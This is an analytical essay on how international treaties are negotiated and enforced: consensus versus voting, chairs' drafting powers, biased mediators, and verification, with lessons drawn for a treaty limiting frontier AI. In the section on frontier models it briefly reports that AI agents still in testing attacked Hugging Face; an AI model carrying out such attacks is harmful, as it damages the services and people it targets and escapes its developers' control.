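| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Conference on Disarmament | General Assembly, 158 to 3, with 5 abstentions | India never signed; the United States and China never ratified; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
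| Landmines, 1997 | CCW | Separate conference in Oslo, without a vote | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW | Separate conference in Dublin, without a vote | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | UN conference that required consensus | General Assembly, 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions | Russia and India; the United States signed but never ratified |
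| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament | UN conference, 122 to 1, with 1 abstention | All nine nuclear-armed states |

States can get around a consensus rule most easily when the text is nearly finished. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria used the rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Five days later, the treaty's supporters passed the same text by a vote in the General Assembly. The United States had insisted on the consensus rule when the process began, to protect its own interests, but the three states that used it were US adversaries.

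India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in Geneva in 1996, so Australia led an effort to bring it to the UN General Assembly, where a majority adopted it despite India's opposition. But the text required 44 named countries, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect, which gave each of them a veto. Nine of the 44 have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force 30 years later. Even so, it has a working network of monitoring stations, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have carried out nuclear explosions in the two decades after it opened for signature.

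Banning landmines required a new process because the CCW's members tightened their rules in 1996 but would not agree to a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a treaty that had not yet been negotiated. The negotiators in Oslo could decide by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and declined to sign when it didn't get them. Under a consensus rule, it could have held out for them or blocked the treaty.

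Norway copied this method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to start negotiations on them. The same conference had also failed to agree on a protocol for mines other than anti-personnel mines after five years of work, as Austria's ambassador complained in a United Nations record. The Dublin rules also allowed a two-thirds vote (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008), but 107 states adopted the ban without needing one.

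In 2011 the United States tried to pass a CCW protocol that would have banned only the oldest types of cluster munitions. About 50 states objected, mostly because they feared it would undermine the stricter treaty. So requiring consensus can also protect a strong rule from a weaker one.

### Is a treaty without the leading powers worth having?

Supporters of the landmine ban argue that a treaty can start without the great powers and grow. The ban opened with 122 signatures in December 1997 and reached about 165 members, which destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. The United States did not join but barely used anti-personnel mines for decades, although the treaty was only one possible reason.

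Major powers can also join a treaty years after it is adopted. China abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and joined it in 2020. France and China stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years and then joined in 1992. Both treaties were fairly easy for China to accept, however, because it could keep exporting weapons under the Arms Trade Treaty and keep its nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

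Critics reply that a ban covering only willing states doesn't address the worst danger, and events since 2022 have strengthened their case. Russia never joined the landmine ban and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia. Ukraine, a member, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty. Recorded casualties climbed back above 6,000 in 2024.

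The five states that left are about 3% of the members. That figure understates the damage, because most members don't expect to fight a neighbour with a large army and gave up little by joining. The treaty has held best among those states. But the mines destroyed 20 years ago are still gone, and a country that leaves has to pay to build or buy new ones.

The nuclear ban treaty is weaker evidence for the supporters. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them had nuclear weapons when it took effect in January 2021, and no nuclear-armed state has given up a warhead because of it. No member has withdrawn, but that is little evidence of the treaty's strength, since members had no nuclear weapons to give up. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and supporters hope this kind of stigma will grow.

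The landmine treaty could remove a large share of the world's landmines without the great powers, because dozens of countries owned and used them. The nuclear ban covers no nuclear weapons, because all nine countries that own them reject it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would fall somewhere in between. The United States, Russia and Israel are among the leading producers, but drones are cheap and many other countries can build them. A treaty among the 163 states that voted for negotiations could therefore restrain a good deal of future use and give their own armies clear rules, but it wouldn't protect Ukrainian soldiers from Russian drones.

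### What this means for frontier models

Frontier models look more like nuclear weapons than landmines in this respect. The United States and China probably have more than five sixths of them, and above that share the weaker universal text did better. If the other 191 UN members banned dangerous training runs, OpenAI and its Chinese competitors could carry on.

Those members would still have some influence, which the landmine campaigners lacked. Russia can make mines without Norway's help, but American and Chinese developers want customers abroad, and the makers of advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company. A group of states could refuse to let in models that had not passed common safety tests, much as members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Restricting chips would require the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to risk angering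 Washington, on which they depend for their defence, so restricting market access is more likely to work. But that can't stop a developer from using a dangerous model at home. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

A majority vote might not produce strict limits. Because so many governments put access to AI first, a conference could instead adopt a treaty about sharing the technology, and the two leading countries could ignore that treaty. Majority voting gives power to the states with the most allies, which may not be the states most worried about dangerous capabilities.

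Requiring consensus among all 193 UN members would be worse. Russia wants any dialogue on AI to rest on consensus, the rule that let its diplomats in Geneva stop a conference in a dispute over the agenda. Consensus has worked for creating bodies without binding powers, such as the UN's scientific panel.

Consensus in a much smaller group is more promising. The United States and China, perhaps with Britain, France and a few others, could agree on a limit first and then open it to everyone else. The United States and China would each have a veto, but they have one in practice under any rule, because no vote can make either of them sign. A small group would at least remove the vetoes of countries that have no frontier models to limit and may be using the talks for other quarrels.

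Such a treaty would also need a clause on when it takes effect. If both the United States and China must ratify first, either can keep it from ever taking effect, a risk the test ban illustrates. If neither has to, the treaty can take effect without binding the companies it was meant for. As a compromise, simpler duties such as reporting incidents and declaring large data centres could begin once a modest number of states have ratified, with the limit on training delayed until both leading countries have joined. The other members could carry out those duties in the meantime, much as the test ban's supporters have operated its monitoring stations.

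## Does an impartial chair help states agree?

A consensus rule lets any state block an agreement, yet conferences with nearly the same members, rules and subject can end very differently. The UN climate summit in Copenhagen broke down in December 2009, but governments reached agreement in Cancún a year later. *The ‘power of process’* argues that power and interests changed little between the two summits, and that much of the difference came from how the host governments and the UN managed the talks. The chair, who presides over the meetings, does much of that work.

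Chairs have little formal power. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) lists what the rules let them do: open and close sessions, enforce procedure, limit speaking time and announce decisions. Chairs also propose compromises and speak with delegations privately, but these are not formal tasks, and chairs can do them only as long as the delegations accept it.

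### Why states give a chair power

Governments guard their authority closely, yet they let one person run their negotiations. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, attributes this to problems that states cannot easily solve among themselves.

One problem is an unstable agenda. Suppose three states can adopt only one measure and decide by majority. State A ranks a limit on AI training first, then wider access to models, then incident reporting. State B ranks access first, then reporting, then the limit. State C ranks reporting first, then the limit, then access. Two of the three prefer the limit to access, two prefer access to reporting, and two prefer reporting to the limit, so they could keep replacing one choice with another indefinitely. A chair can end this by holding two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining measure, but the measure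 held back for the second vote always wins.

States also hide how little they would accept. Suppose the same three states are dividing a fund of $100 million, and would settle for $25 million, $30 million and $36 million. These minimums add up to $91 million, so a deal is possible. But in public each state asks for $10 million more than its minimum. The demands add up to $121 million, so a deal looks impossible. A chair who hears the true minimums in private can propose $28 million, $33 million and $39 million, which gives each state $3 million more than its minimum.

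This works only if the states are reasonably honest with the chair. If A says it needs 31 million and the others tell the truth, an equal division of the remaining 3 million gives A 32 million instead of 28 million. If all three exaggerate by 4 million, their stated minimums add up to 103 million, more than is available, and the chair finds no deal either. The chair must therefore be able to question what delegations say in private, which is easier for someone who knows the subject and has talked to the other delegations.

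Tallberg adds a further reason, which is that a group sometimes has to bargain with outsiders and needs one person to speak for it.

In return, the chair learns things that no delegation knows and controls who speaks, when, and about which draft. A chair can use these advantages for private ends. In the example, the chair could propose 26, 31 and 43 million, which would leave all three states better off than no deal but give C most of the surplus. Under consensus, the chair can steer only 9 million this way. If two states could decide, the chair could win over A and B with 55 million and steer the other 45 million. Tallberg therefore expects chairs to have more influence over who gains when states can vote.

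Tallberg's study of the European Union covers the treaty talks of 2000, which France chaired. France came out of them with as many votes in the EU's Council as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. France might have got this result without chairing the talks, but chairing them did not prevent it.

States have several ways to limit abuse by the chair. The G20 rotates its presidency, so each government gets a turn and has a reason to tolerate the others. Conferences that elect a chair can choose someone whose government holds moderate views or cares little about the outcome. They can also appoint two chairs who watch each other, like the co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI. An international official who chairs the talks is less likely to favour one government, but may favour their organisation's goals.

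### The tools

Most of a chair's influence comes from a few procedural choices.

| Tool | How it can help | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order of issues | Delegates spend their time where agreement is possible | States whose issues come last suspect a trick |
| Small groups | Delegates can try out ideas without making a speech to 190 governments | Those left outside reject the result |
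| Confidential consultations | The chair learns what each state really needs | States exaggerate, or suspect favouritism |
| Chair's text | One draft replaces many competing ones | Delegations reject the draft and blame the chair |
| Deadline | States stop holding back concessions | Tired delegates make mistakes, or leaders go home |
| Ruling that consensus exists | A lone objector cannot stop everyone else | The objector retaliates later |

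A chair can draft either a compilation text or a chair's text. A compilation text gathers all the proposals and puts the disputed words in square brackets. Delegations rarely object to it, but they still have to make the choices themselves. A chair's text contains the chair's own compromises. It can save months of work, but a delegation that dislikes the compromises can reject the whole draft. The United Nations' advice to committee chairs, *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, notes that many experienced chairs treat personal initiatives as a last resort. They prefer to appoint a "friend of the chair", a delegate who looks for agreement on one issue.

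A chair's boldest tool is to rule that consensus exists despite an objection. At the end of the Cancún summit, Bolivia objected to the agreement, and the Mexican chair, Patricia Espinosa, declared it adopted anyway, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Bolivia could do little about it. In Doha in 2012, a Qatari chair overruled Russia in the same way. In June 2013, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus refused to accept the agenda of a climate body meeting in Bonn, and the body lost its whole two-week session. Such a ruling works best against a state that the others do not need. It would be close to useless against the United States or China in talks on frontier models, since neither would carry out a limit it had openly rejected.

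### Four chairs and their texts

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opened in 1973 with well over 100 governments and a mass of competing proposals on fishing, shipping and the seabed. In 1975 its president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairs of the three main committees to write one draft text each. The drafts were not binding, but a state that wanted different wording now had to persuade others to change the shared draft, and proposals with little support dropped out.

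The method gave the chairs a lot of power, and one of them overused it. In 1977 Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on seabed mining, moved a compromise that other delegates had worked out towards the position of the developing countries. The Americans protested. The conference then barred the president and committee chairs from revising the text on their own unless the full meeting showed widespread and substantial support for the change.

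The conference adopted the treaty in 1982 by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The single text had kept the talks together for seven years, but President Ronald Reagan's government voted against the treaty, mainly because of its mining rules. The United States has still not joined.

Adolf von Wagner, the German diplomat who chaired the chemical weapons talks in 1992, inherited a draft that delegates had been revising since the 1980s and that was still full of brackets marking disputed text. Australia had offered a model of a complete treaty that March. Von Wagner then produced a full text with his own compromises, accepted limited changes, and by early September had a treaty that the conference could pass on to the General Assembly. Several developing countries disliked parts of it but did not block it. President George H. W. Bush had removed the hardest obstacle in May 1991, before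 von Wagner started, by dropping the American demands to keep a small stockpile for years and to retain a right to retaliate with chemical weapons.

Tibor Tóth of Hungary tried the same approach with the proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2001, after more than six years of talks, he circulated a complete text of about 200 pages. Some states, including China and Iran, preferred to keep working from the old bracketed draft. The talks collapsed after the American delegation rejected Tóth's whole text in July. The delegation said that inspections would not reliably detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and business secrets, and that redrafting could not fix these problems.

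Von Wagner and Tóth were both experienced diplomats from medium-sized countries, and both used a chair's text to replace wording that states had disputed for years. Better chairing probably would not have saved Tóth's treaty. The American government wanted a chemical treaty in 1992 but did not want inspections of biological laboratories in 2001. Chemical companies had also helped design the inspections under the chemical treaty, whereas much of the American drug industry opposed the inspections Tóth proposed.

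Raúl Estrada-Oyuela of Argentina had more freedom as chair of the Kyoto talks in December 1997, where governments negotiated the first binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. He took the draft through its last session article by article, working all night and past the official end of the conference. When China and India clashed with the United States over emissions trading, he stopped the meeting, consulted, and came back with a short article that allowed trading but left its rules for later. He dropped an article on voluntary targets for developing countries when it was clear they would not accept it. Then he declared agreement and moved on before anyone could reopen the point.

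This was skilful, and it probably saved the Kyoto Protocol. But a chair can do little about a state's domestic politics. Five months earlier, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it.

### Copenhagen and Paris

The clearest evidence on trust in the chair comes from the climate summits of 2009 and 2015, which both sought a worldwide agreement by consensus under the same convention. Walker and Biedenkopf compare the two summits, using 31 interviews, mostly with negotiators, to examine whether delegates thought the chair competent, fair and well disposed towards them.

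Denmark chaired the 2009 summit. Its lead negotiator, Thomas Becker, had warm relations with developing countries and had promised them an unbiased process. But a rival team in the prime minister's office preferred to settle matters with the most powerful governments. Becker left in October. The prime minister's team wrote a compromise text and discussed it secretly with a small group of countries. A version that leaned towards the United States leaked to *The Guardian* on the second day of the summit.

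After that, delegates refused the Danes nearly everything, including permission to form a small group to break the deadlock. When Denmark announced a new compromise text in the second week, delegates rejected it without reading it, although one experienced negotiator thought it was balanced. They spent an entire day arguing about procedure, and by the final session the visiting presidents and prime ministers had gone home. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who had taken over as chair, called for a vote in a body that decides by consensus. Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Sudan and Venezuela then opposed the short accord that Barack Obama had negotiated with Brazil, China, India and South Africa, and the conference did not adopt it.

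France, which chaired the 2015 summit, tried to avoid these problems. Its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, travelled constantly in the year before. His team gave difficult delegates responsibilities in the talks. Claudia Salerno of Venezuela, who had cut her hand banging her nameplate in protest at Copenhagen, took charge of the preamble. France also persuaded delegations to skip the usual opening quarrel over procedure, which saved a day. It waited until near the end to move the talks behind closed doors and take over the drafting. Delegates agreed to work from its compromise text instead of a compilation of their own proposals.

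Delegates at the 2015 Paris climate talks trusted the chair, French foreign minister Laurent Fabius, enough to let France change a word in the final text. The text said that developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, which the United States could not accept because a legal duty would have needed approval from a hostile Senate. France called the word a typing error and changed it to "should", and nobody in the hall objected.

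The comparison has weaknesses. Negotiators who remember a failed summit are likely to think badly of its chair. Circumstances had also improved by 2015, since the United States and China had announced a joint position on climate a year earlier, renewable energy was cheaper, and each country could set its own target. Walker and Biedenkopf accept that the chair was only one of several causes. Their argument is more convincing because states reached agreement in Cancún a year after Copenhagen, before most of these changes. The rejection of the second Danish text also supports it, because delegates who had not read the text must have been judging its source.

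But France wasn't neutral about the result. According to Walker and Biedenkopf, it chose the more ambitious of two options whenever it could do so without exceeding any delegation's limits. Delegates trusted it because they could see where the wording came from and could reach the chair at any hour. Apparently a chair can push quite hard on substance as long as it is fair about procedure.

### The plastics treaty

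Talks on a treaty against plastic pollution began in 2022 and were meant to take two years. About 100 countries want to limit plastic production. Oil producers such as Saudi Arabia, along with the United States, want the treaty to deal mainly with waste.

At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, issued his own draft two days before the end. More than 80 countries rejected it, according to Down To Earth's *Global plastics treaty talks hit rock bottom on last day* (2025). He sent round a revised version at 12:48 a.m. on the last night, less than six hours before he opened the final meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 15 August 2025* (2025). The revision did not satisfy the countries that wanted an ambitious treaty. A chair's text should leave delegates with one draft, but they had four, according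 to IISD's *Compromise Eludes Negotiators Leaving Plastic Treaty in the Balance* (2025), and nobody knew which would be the basis for further talks.

Vayas resigned later that year. Governments spent hours trying to agree on a successor, then voted on 7 February 2026, choosing Julio Cordano of Chile over candidates from Senegal and Pakistan, AFP reported. Cordano has since relied on informal meetings of the heads of delegation. He told The New Indian Express, in *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, that the meeting in Nairobi that summer would make no decisions and would help him write a reference document. Some supporters of a strong treaty complained of being shut out, according to Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*.

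The plastics treaty chair calls his document an "aid to negotiations", not a draft treaty, which makes it harder to reject. In August he told Packaging Insights, for *UN Global Plastics Treaty*, that it was not for him to comment on specific elements of the text. But even writing a list of options requires a chair to make choices. KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports that the latest version has a new article on the treaty's scope, with wording that delegates could use to exclude plastic production, or just production levels. Environmental groups call this biased towards the oil producers. An American industry association welcomed the document as a step forward on procedure, though it still opposes rules on chemicals.

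Cordano replies that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty. He has a point under the consensus rule, because Saudi Arabia can block a production limit whoever is chairing. However, the countries that want a limit can block too, and they rejected Vayas's drafts. Part of the anger at both chairs is therefore anger at the consensus rule. The heads of delegation are due to discuss the document in the second week of December, and formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026), but no one has yet found a compromise between the two camps.

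### Can a biased mediator be more believable?

In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that impartiality can make a mediator useless, although most people assume that mediators should be impartial. His model concerns a mediator who knows whether one side is ready to fight and advises the other how much to demand.

Suppose a state and its rival dispute something worth 100, and the state can demand either 50 or 80 of it. The rival would certainly grant 50, but the state thinks there is a 40% chance that it would fight rather than grant 80. A fight would be worth 30 to the state. Demanding 80 is therefore worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 on average, more than the 50 it could get safely, so the state demands 80 and accepts a 40% risk of war.

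Suppose a mediator who knows the rival's intentions tells the state, "They will fight." A mediator who cares only about peace would say this whether or not it was true, because a state that believed it would ask for 50 and avoid war. The state therefore learns nothing from the warning. A mediator who wants the state to do well would give the warning only when it was true, so the state can believe it. The state then asks for 50 when warned and 80 otherwise, avoids every war, and expects 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68.

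In the Falklands crisis of 1982, one of Kydd's examples, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the islands they had occupied. He was right, but they did not withdraw. They had reason to suspect a bluff because the United States was Britain's closest ally, though they may have misjudged Britain for other reasons.

Other scholars add that a biased mediator can make sure that the side it favours gets what the agreement promised. But in a 2009 model of interventions by major powers, an unbiased power can also make peace more likely, because it looks for terms that both adversaries can accept. When Algeria mediated between the United States and Iran over the American hostages in Tehran, it was neutral and did work that neither government would have trusted to a friend of the other. It carried and explained messages, and its central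 bank held Iranian money in escrow until the 52 hostages left in January 1981.

Kydd's argument is about advice to one side in a two-sided crisis, so it is much less useful to a chair who faces 190 governments and can't be a friend to each of them. But it does reveal a weakness in chairs who badly want a treaty. They have a reason to tell every delegation that the others won't move any further, and experienced delegates know this.

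### Camp David

President Jimmy Carter's mediation between Egypt and Israel in September 1978 appears to show that a biased mediator can succeed. The United States was Israel's main ally and weapons supplier. Yet after 13 days at Camp David, Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin signed a framework for peace, and a peace treaty followed in March 1979.

Carter used many of a chair's tools. Sadat and Begin argued so bitterly face to face that he kept them apart and went between them. His team wrote a single text and revised it 23 times, asking each side for criticism instead of concessions. By Carter's account, Sadat also told him privately, near the start, which concessions he could make. This almost exactly matches Tallberg's example of a chair who knows what deal is possible.

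Kydd's theory partly fits this case. Carter told Begin that Egypt would not sign unless Israel gave up its settlements in the Sinai desert, and a warning from Israel's protector was easier to believe than one from a country with no ties to Israel. But Begin did not see Carter as a friend. Carter liked Sadat better, and Begin's delegation knew it, so it isn't clear which way Carter was biased.

Carter could also offer money, which no information-based theory of mediation requires. The United States gave or lent Israel about $3 billion. Most of this was loans for arms and for moving Israeli forces, and part was to replace air bases that Israel was leaving in Sinai. The United States also offered Egypt well over $1 billion in military aid. When Sadat packed to leave the talks, Carter warned him that leaving would damage Egypt's relations with the United States. Begin and Sadat might have reached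 the same terms without the money, but they had failed to do so in the previous ten months. Camp David therefore shows that a partial mediator can succeed, but not that partiality was the reason.

The Camp David agreement held where the countries at the talks could carry it out themselves. Its plan for Palestinian self-government was not carried out, partly because the Palestinians had taken no part in the talks. Carter and Begin also left with different ideas of how long Israel had promised to stop building settlements in the West Bank. Carter thought it was for as long as the talks on self-government lasted, while Begin said it was for three months.

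### What a chair cannot supply

Carter had leverage as a mediator because he could reward an agreement and punish a refusal. A presiding officer usually has only procedural powers, some private knowledge and whatever trust the delegates offer. Blavoukos and Bourantonis find that the chair's mandate, resources and decision-making rules limit its influence. As chair, Robert in den Bosch could write and revise a text on autonomous weapons for years, but he could not make Russia want a treaty through his knowledge or drafting.

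Blavoukos and Bourantonis (2015), in *Issue Salience and Controversy*, note that talks on prominent and disputed subjects are more likely to fail, and that the chair matters more in them. Frontier AI would be such a subject. No outside country could do what Carter did, because none could win over both the United States and China with rewards or threats. A chair could still find a deal if the two governments were hiding from each other what they would accept. For example, Washington might accept a smaller lead in return for inspections, and Beijing might accept inspections in return for chips. But if the smallest lead that Washington would accept was larger than the largest that Beijing would accept, there would be no deal for the chair to find.

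A chair also cannot inspect a data centre, guarantee a continued supply of chips, or get the Senate to approve a treaty. The chair may not even be able to learn the least a government would accept, because the government may not have decided. American departments appear to have disagreed about the export rules of November 2026, and a chair who spoke confidentially with one of them might not have learned what the others would accept.

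Choosing the chair would be difficult. A British minister would seem too close to Washington, and an official who has spent years calling for AI controls could seem too eager for any agreement. Two chairs, one trusted by each side, might do better than one neutral person. If Kydd is right, the United States would more readily believe a close ally who said China really would walk out, and China would more readily believe a government it trusts. The two chairs would have to compare what the governments told them in private, and each government would have to allow it.

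## When do agreements between rivals hold?

After governments sign an agreement, each has to decide year after year whether to comply, and no authority can force a great power to do so. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in almost every attempt at cooperation, states first haggle over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. Political scientists usually study enforcement with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, either player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate.

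### How quickly must a state catch a cheat?

Suppose two states agree to limit AI training, and each gets a benefit of 3 per period while both comply. A state that cheats gets 5 per period until its rival finds out. The deal then ends for good, and each state gets 1 per period. Each state values a benefit in the next period at 0.9 times the same benefit now, so keeping the deal forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30.

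A state that cheats for k periods before its rival notices gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later period. Cheating is then worth 50 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 10 × 0.9ᵏ, or 50 − 40 × 0.9ᵏ. Keeping the deal is at least as good if 0.9ᵏ is at least one half.

| Periods before the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.0 | 30 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 30 |
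| 6 | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 30 |
| Never | 50.0 | 30 |

The deal therefore holds if each state can detect cheating within six periods, and fails if detection takes seven or more. If detection takes k periods, the deal holds only when 0.9ᵏ is at least (cheating payoff − cooperation payoff) ÷ (cheating payoff − breakdown payoff), which here is (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

An uneven deal is harder to enforce. If one state gets 4 per period and the other gets 2, the state getting 2 has less to lose and will cheat unless its rival can catch it within two periods. Political instability has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance each period that the deal will collapse for an unrelated reason, such as an election, the time limit for catching a cheater falls from six periods to three.

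States that care more about the future are easier to hold to a deal, but Fearon shows that they may take longer to reach one. They give more weight to the many years they will live under its terms, so each has more reason to hold out for better ones. In his model, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected delay.

All of this assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat. If cheating wins a permanent advantage, the cheat can collect 5 forever, which is worth 50. To prevent this, detection and response together must take less time than breakout. Suppose breakout takes ten months and detection takes four. A three-month response would be in time, but if governments spend eight months arguing about the evidence, they will be too late.

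Inspectors may also miss some cheating altogether. If they take six periods to catch a cheater, they must succeed just over 94% of the time to make cheating unattractive, because the gain from escaping detection is so large. If they take one period, 56% is enough.

### The Agreed Framework

Four nuclear agreements show how deals between rivals end. They can't show how often this happens, since all four are over.

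| Agreement | Did anyone cheat? | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | North Korea enriched uranium in secret | Cheating and American domestic politics |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015–2025 | Iran broke the main limits only after the United States left | American domestic politics |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | Russia did, according to the United States and its allies | Cheating, with China as an additional reason |
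| New START, 2011–2026 | Russia halted inspections and may have slightly exceeded one limit | The treaty's time limit, changed interests and a dispute over including China |

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze a small working reactor, the plant that extracted plutonium from its fuel, and the construction of two much larger reactors. In return, an international consortium, KEDO, would build the country two power reactors less suited to making weapons. Until they were finished, North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

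The freeze worked while it lasted. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* cites a former American ambassador to South Korea who thought that without the freeze, North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. The estimate is probably high, but the two unfinished reactors were designed to be ten and forty times as powerful as the working one.

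The rewards came slowly. KEDO was supposed to finish the first reactor in 2003, but its builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002, partly because of North Korea's 1998 missile test. North Korea did not have to accept full inspections until a "significant portion" of the project was complete, so the delay postponed those inspections too.

Meanwhile, North Korea was working on uranium enrichment, which the inspectors at its frozen reactor could not see. American intelligence uncovered the programme in 2002, and US envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials that October. KEDO then stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor, and at the end of the month expelled the inspectors.

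The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* records that President George W. Bush blamed North Korea, saying it had enriched uranium while the United States kept its word. But some of his officials had wanted to end the agreement anyway. John Bolton, then the under secretary of state for arms control, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". North Korea's cheating gave them a good reason to respond, and domestic politics helped determine what the response would be.

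Washington's response to the enrichment programme was probably a mistake. The programme was still some way from producing a bomb, while the frozen plutonium was much closer to use. Washington could have demanded an end to enrichment and tried to keep the freeze. Instead, it let the whole agreement collapse, which reopened the faster plutonium route to a bomb.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers came much closer to meeting the timing condition. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For the first ten years, it could enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

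Inspectors had daily access to the main enrichment plant, so they could expect to notice a violation there long before Iran had enough material for a bomb. Sanctions could also return quickly. If one of the other parties complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could not use a veto to protect Iran from sanctions, because blocking that resolution would bring them back.

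The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. He objected that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. These were real gaps, but the previous American administration had accepted them when it agreed to the deal.

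Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, and its breakout time later fell to weeks. Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of sanctions on 28 August 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the Europeans had offered to wait if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium.

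On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. The sanctions came back eight days later. Iran argued that the three European countries had lost the right to restore them by effectively leaving the deal themselves, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*.

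The mechanism worked as intended, but it applied only to Iran. The deal imposed no comparable penalty on the United States for leaving, and Iran's only strong response was to rebuild the capability the deal had limited.

### Two missile treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

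In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile forbidden by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. American intelligence later concluded that Russia had probably begun developing the missile by the mid-2000s. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

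A slow response was less dangerous here than it would have been with Iran, because a few extra cruise missiles could not give Russia a decisive advantage over a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. But Russia could deploy the missile while the two governments argued. The treaty ended mainly because Russia cheated, though American officials also wanted to counter China, which had never joined and had built hundreds of missiles of the forbidden type. Russian leaders had complained for years that the treaty bound them but not their neighbours.

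New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them because of American support for Ukraine. Without inspectors, the United States could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

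New START allowed one extension, which the two sides used in 2021. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, though without verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that Trump first called this a good idea, then told an interviewer in January, "if it expires, it expires". The United States had not replied to the offer when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

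New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended because of wider political changes rather than a possible small violation. The war in Ukraine had made Russia unwilling to admit American inspectors, and China's rise as a nuclear power had made the United States less interested in limits shared only with Russia. Trump wants China in a new agreement, but China refuses because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have (The New Arab, *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms*, 2026).

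### Do states promise only what is easy?

Most international agreements have a better record than these four. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes were among the researchers who found that states usually comply and that punishment has little to do with it. These researchers attribute failures to comply mostly to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control. They recommend better ways to settle disputes, practical help and more openness.

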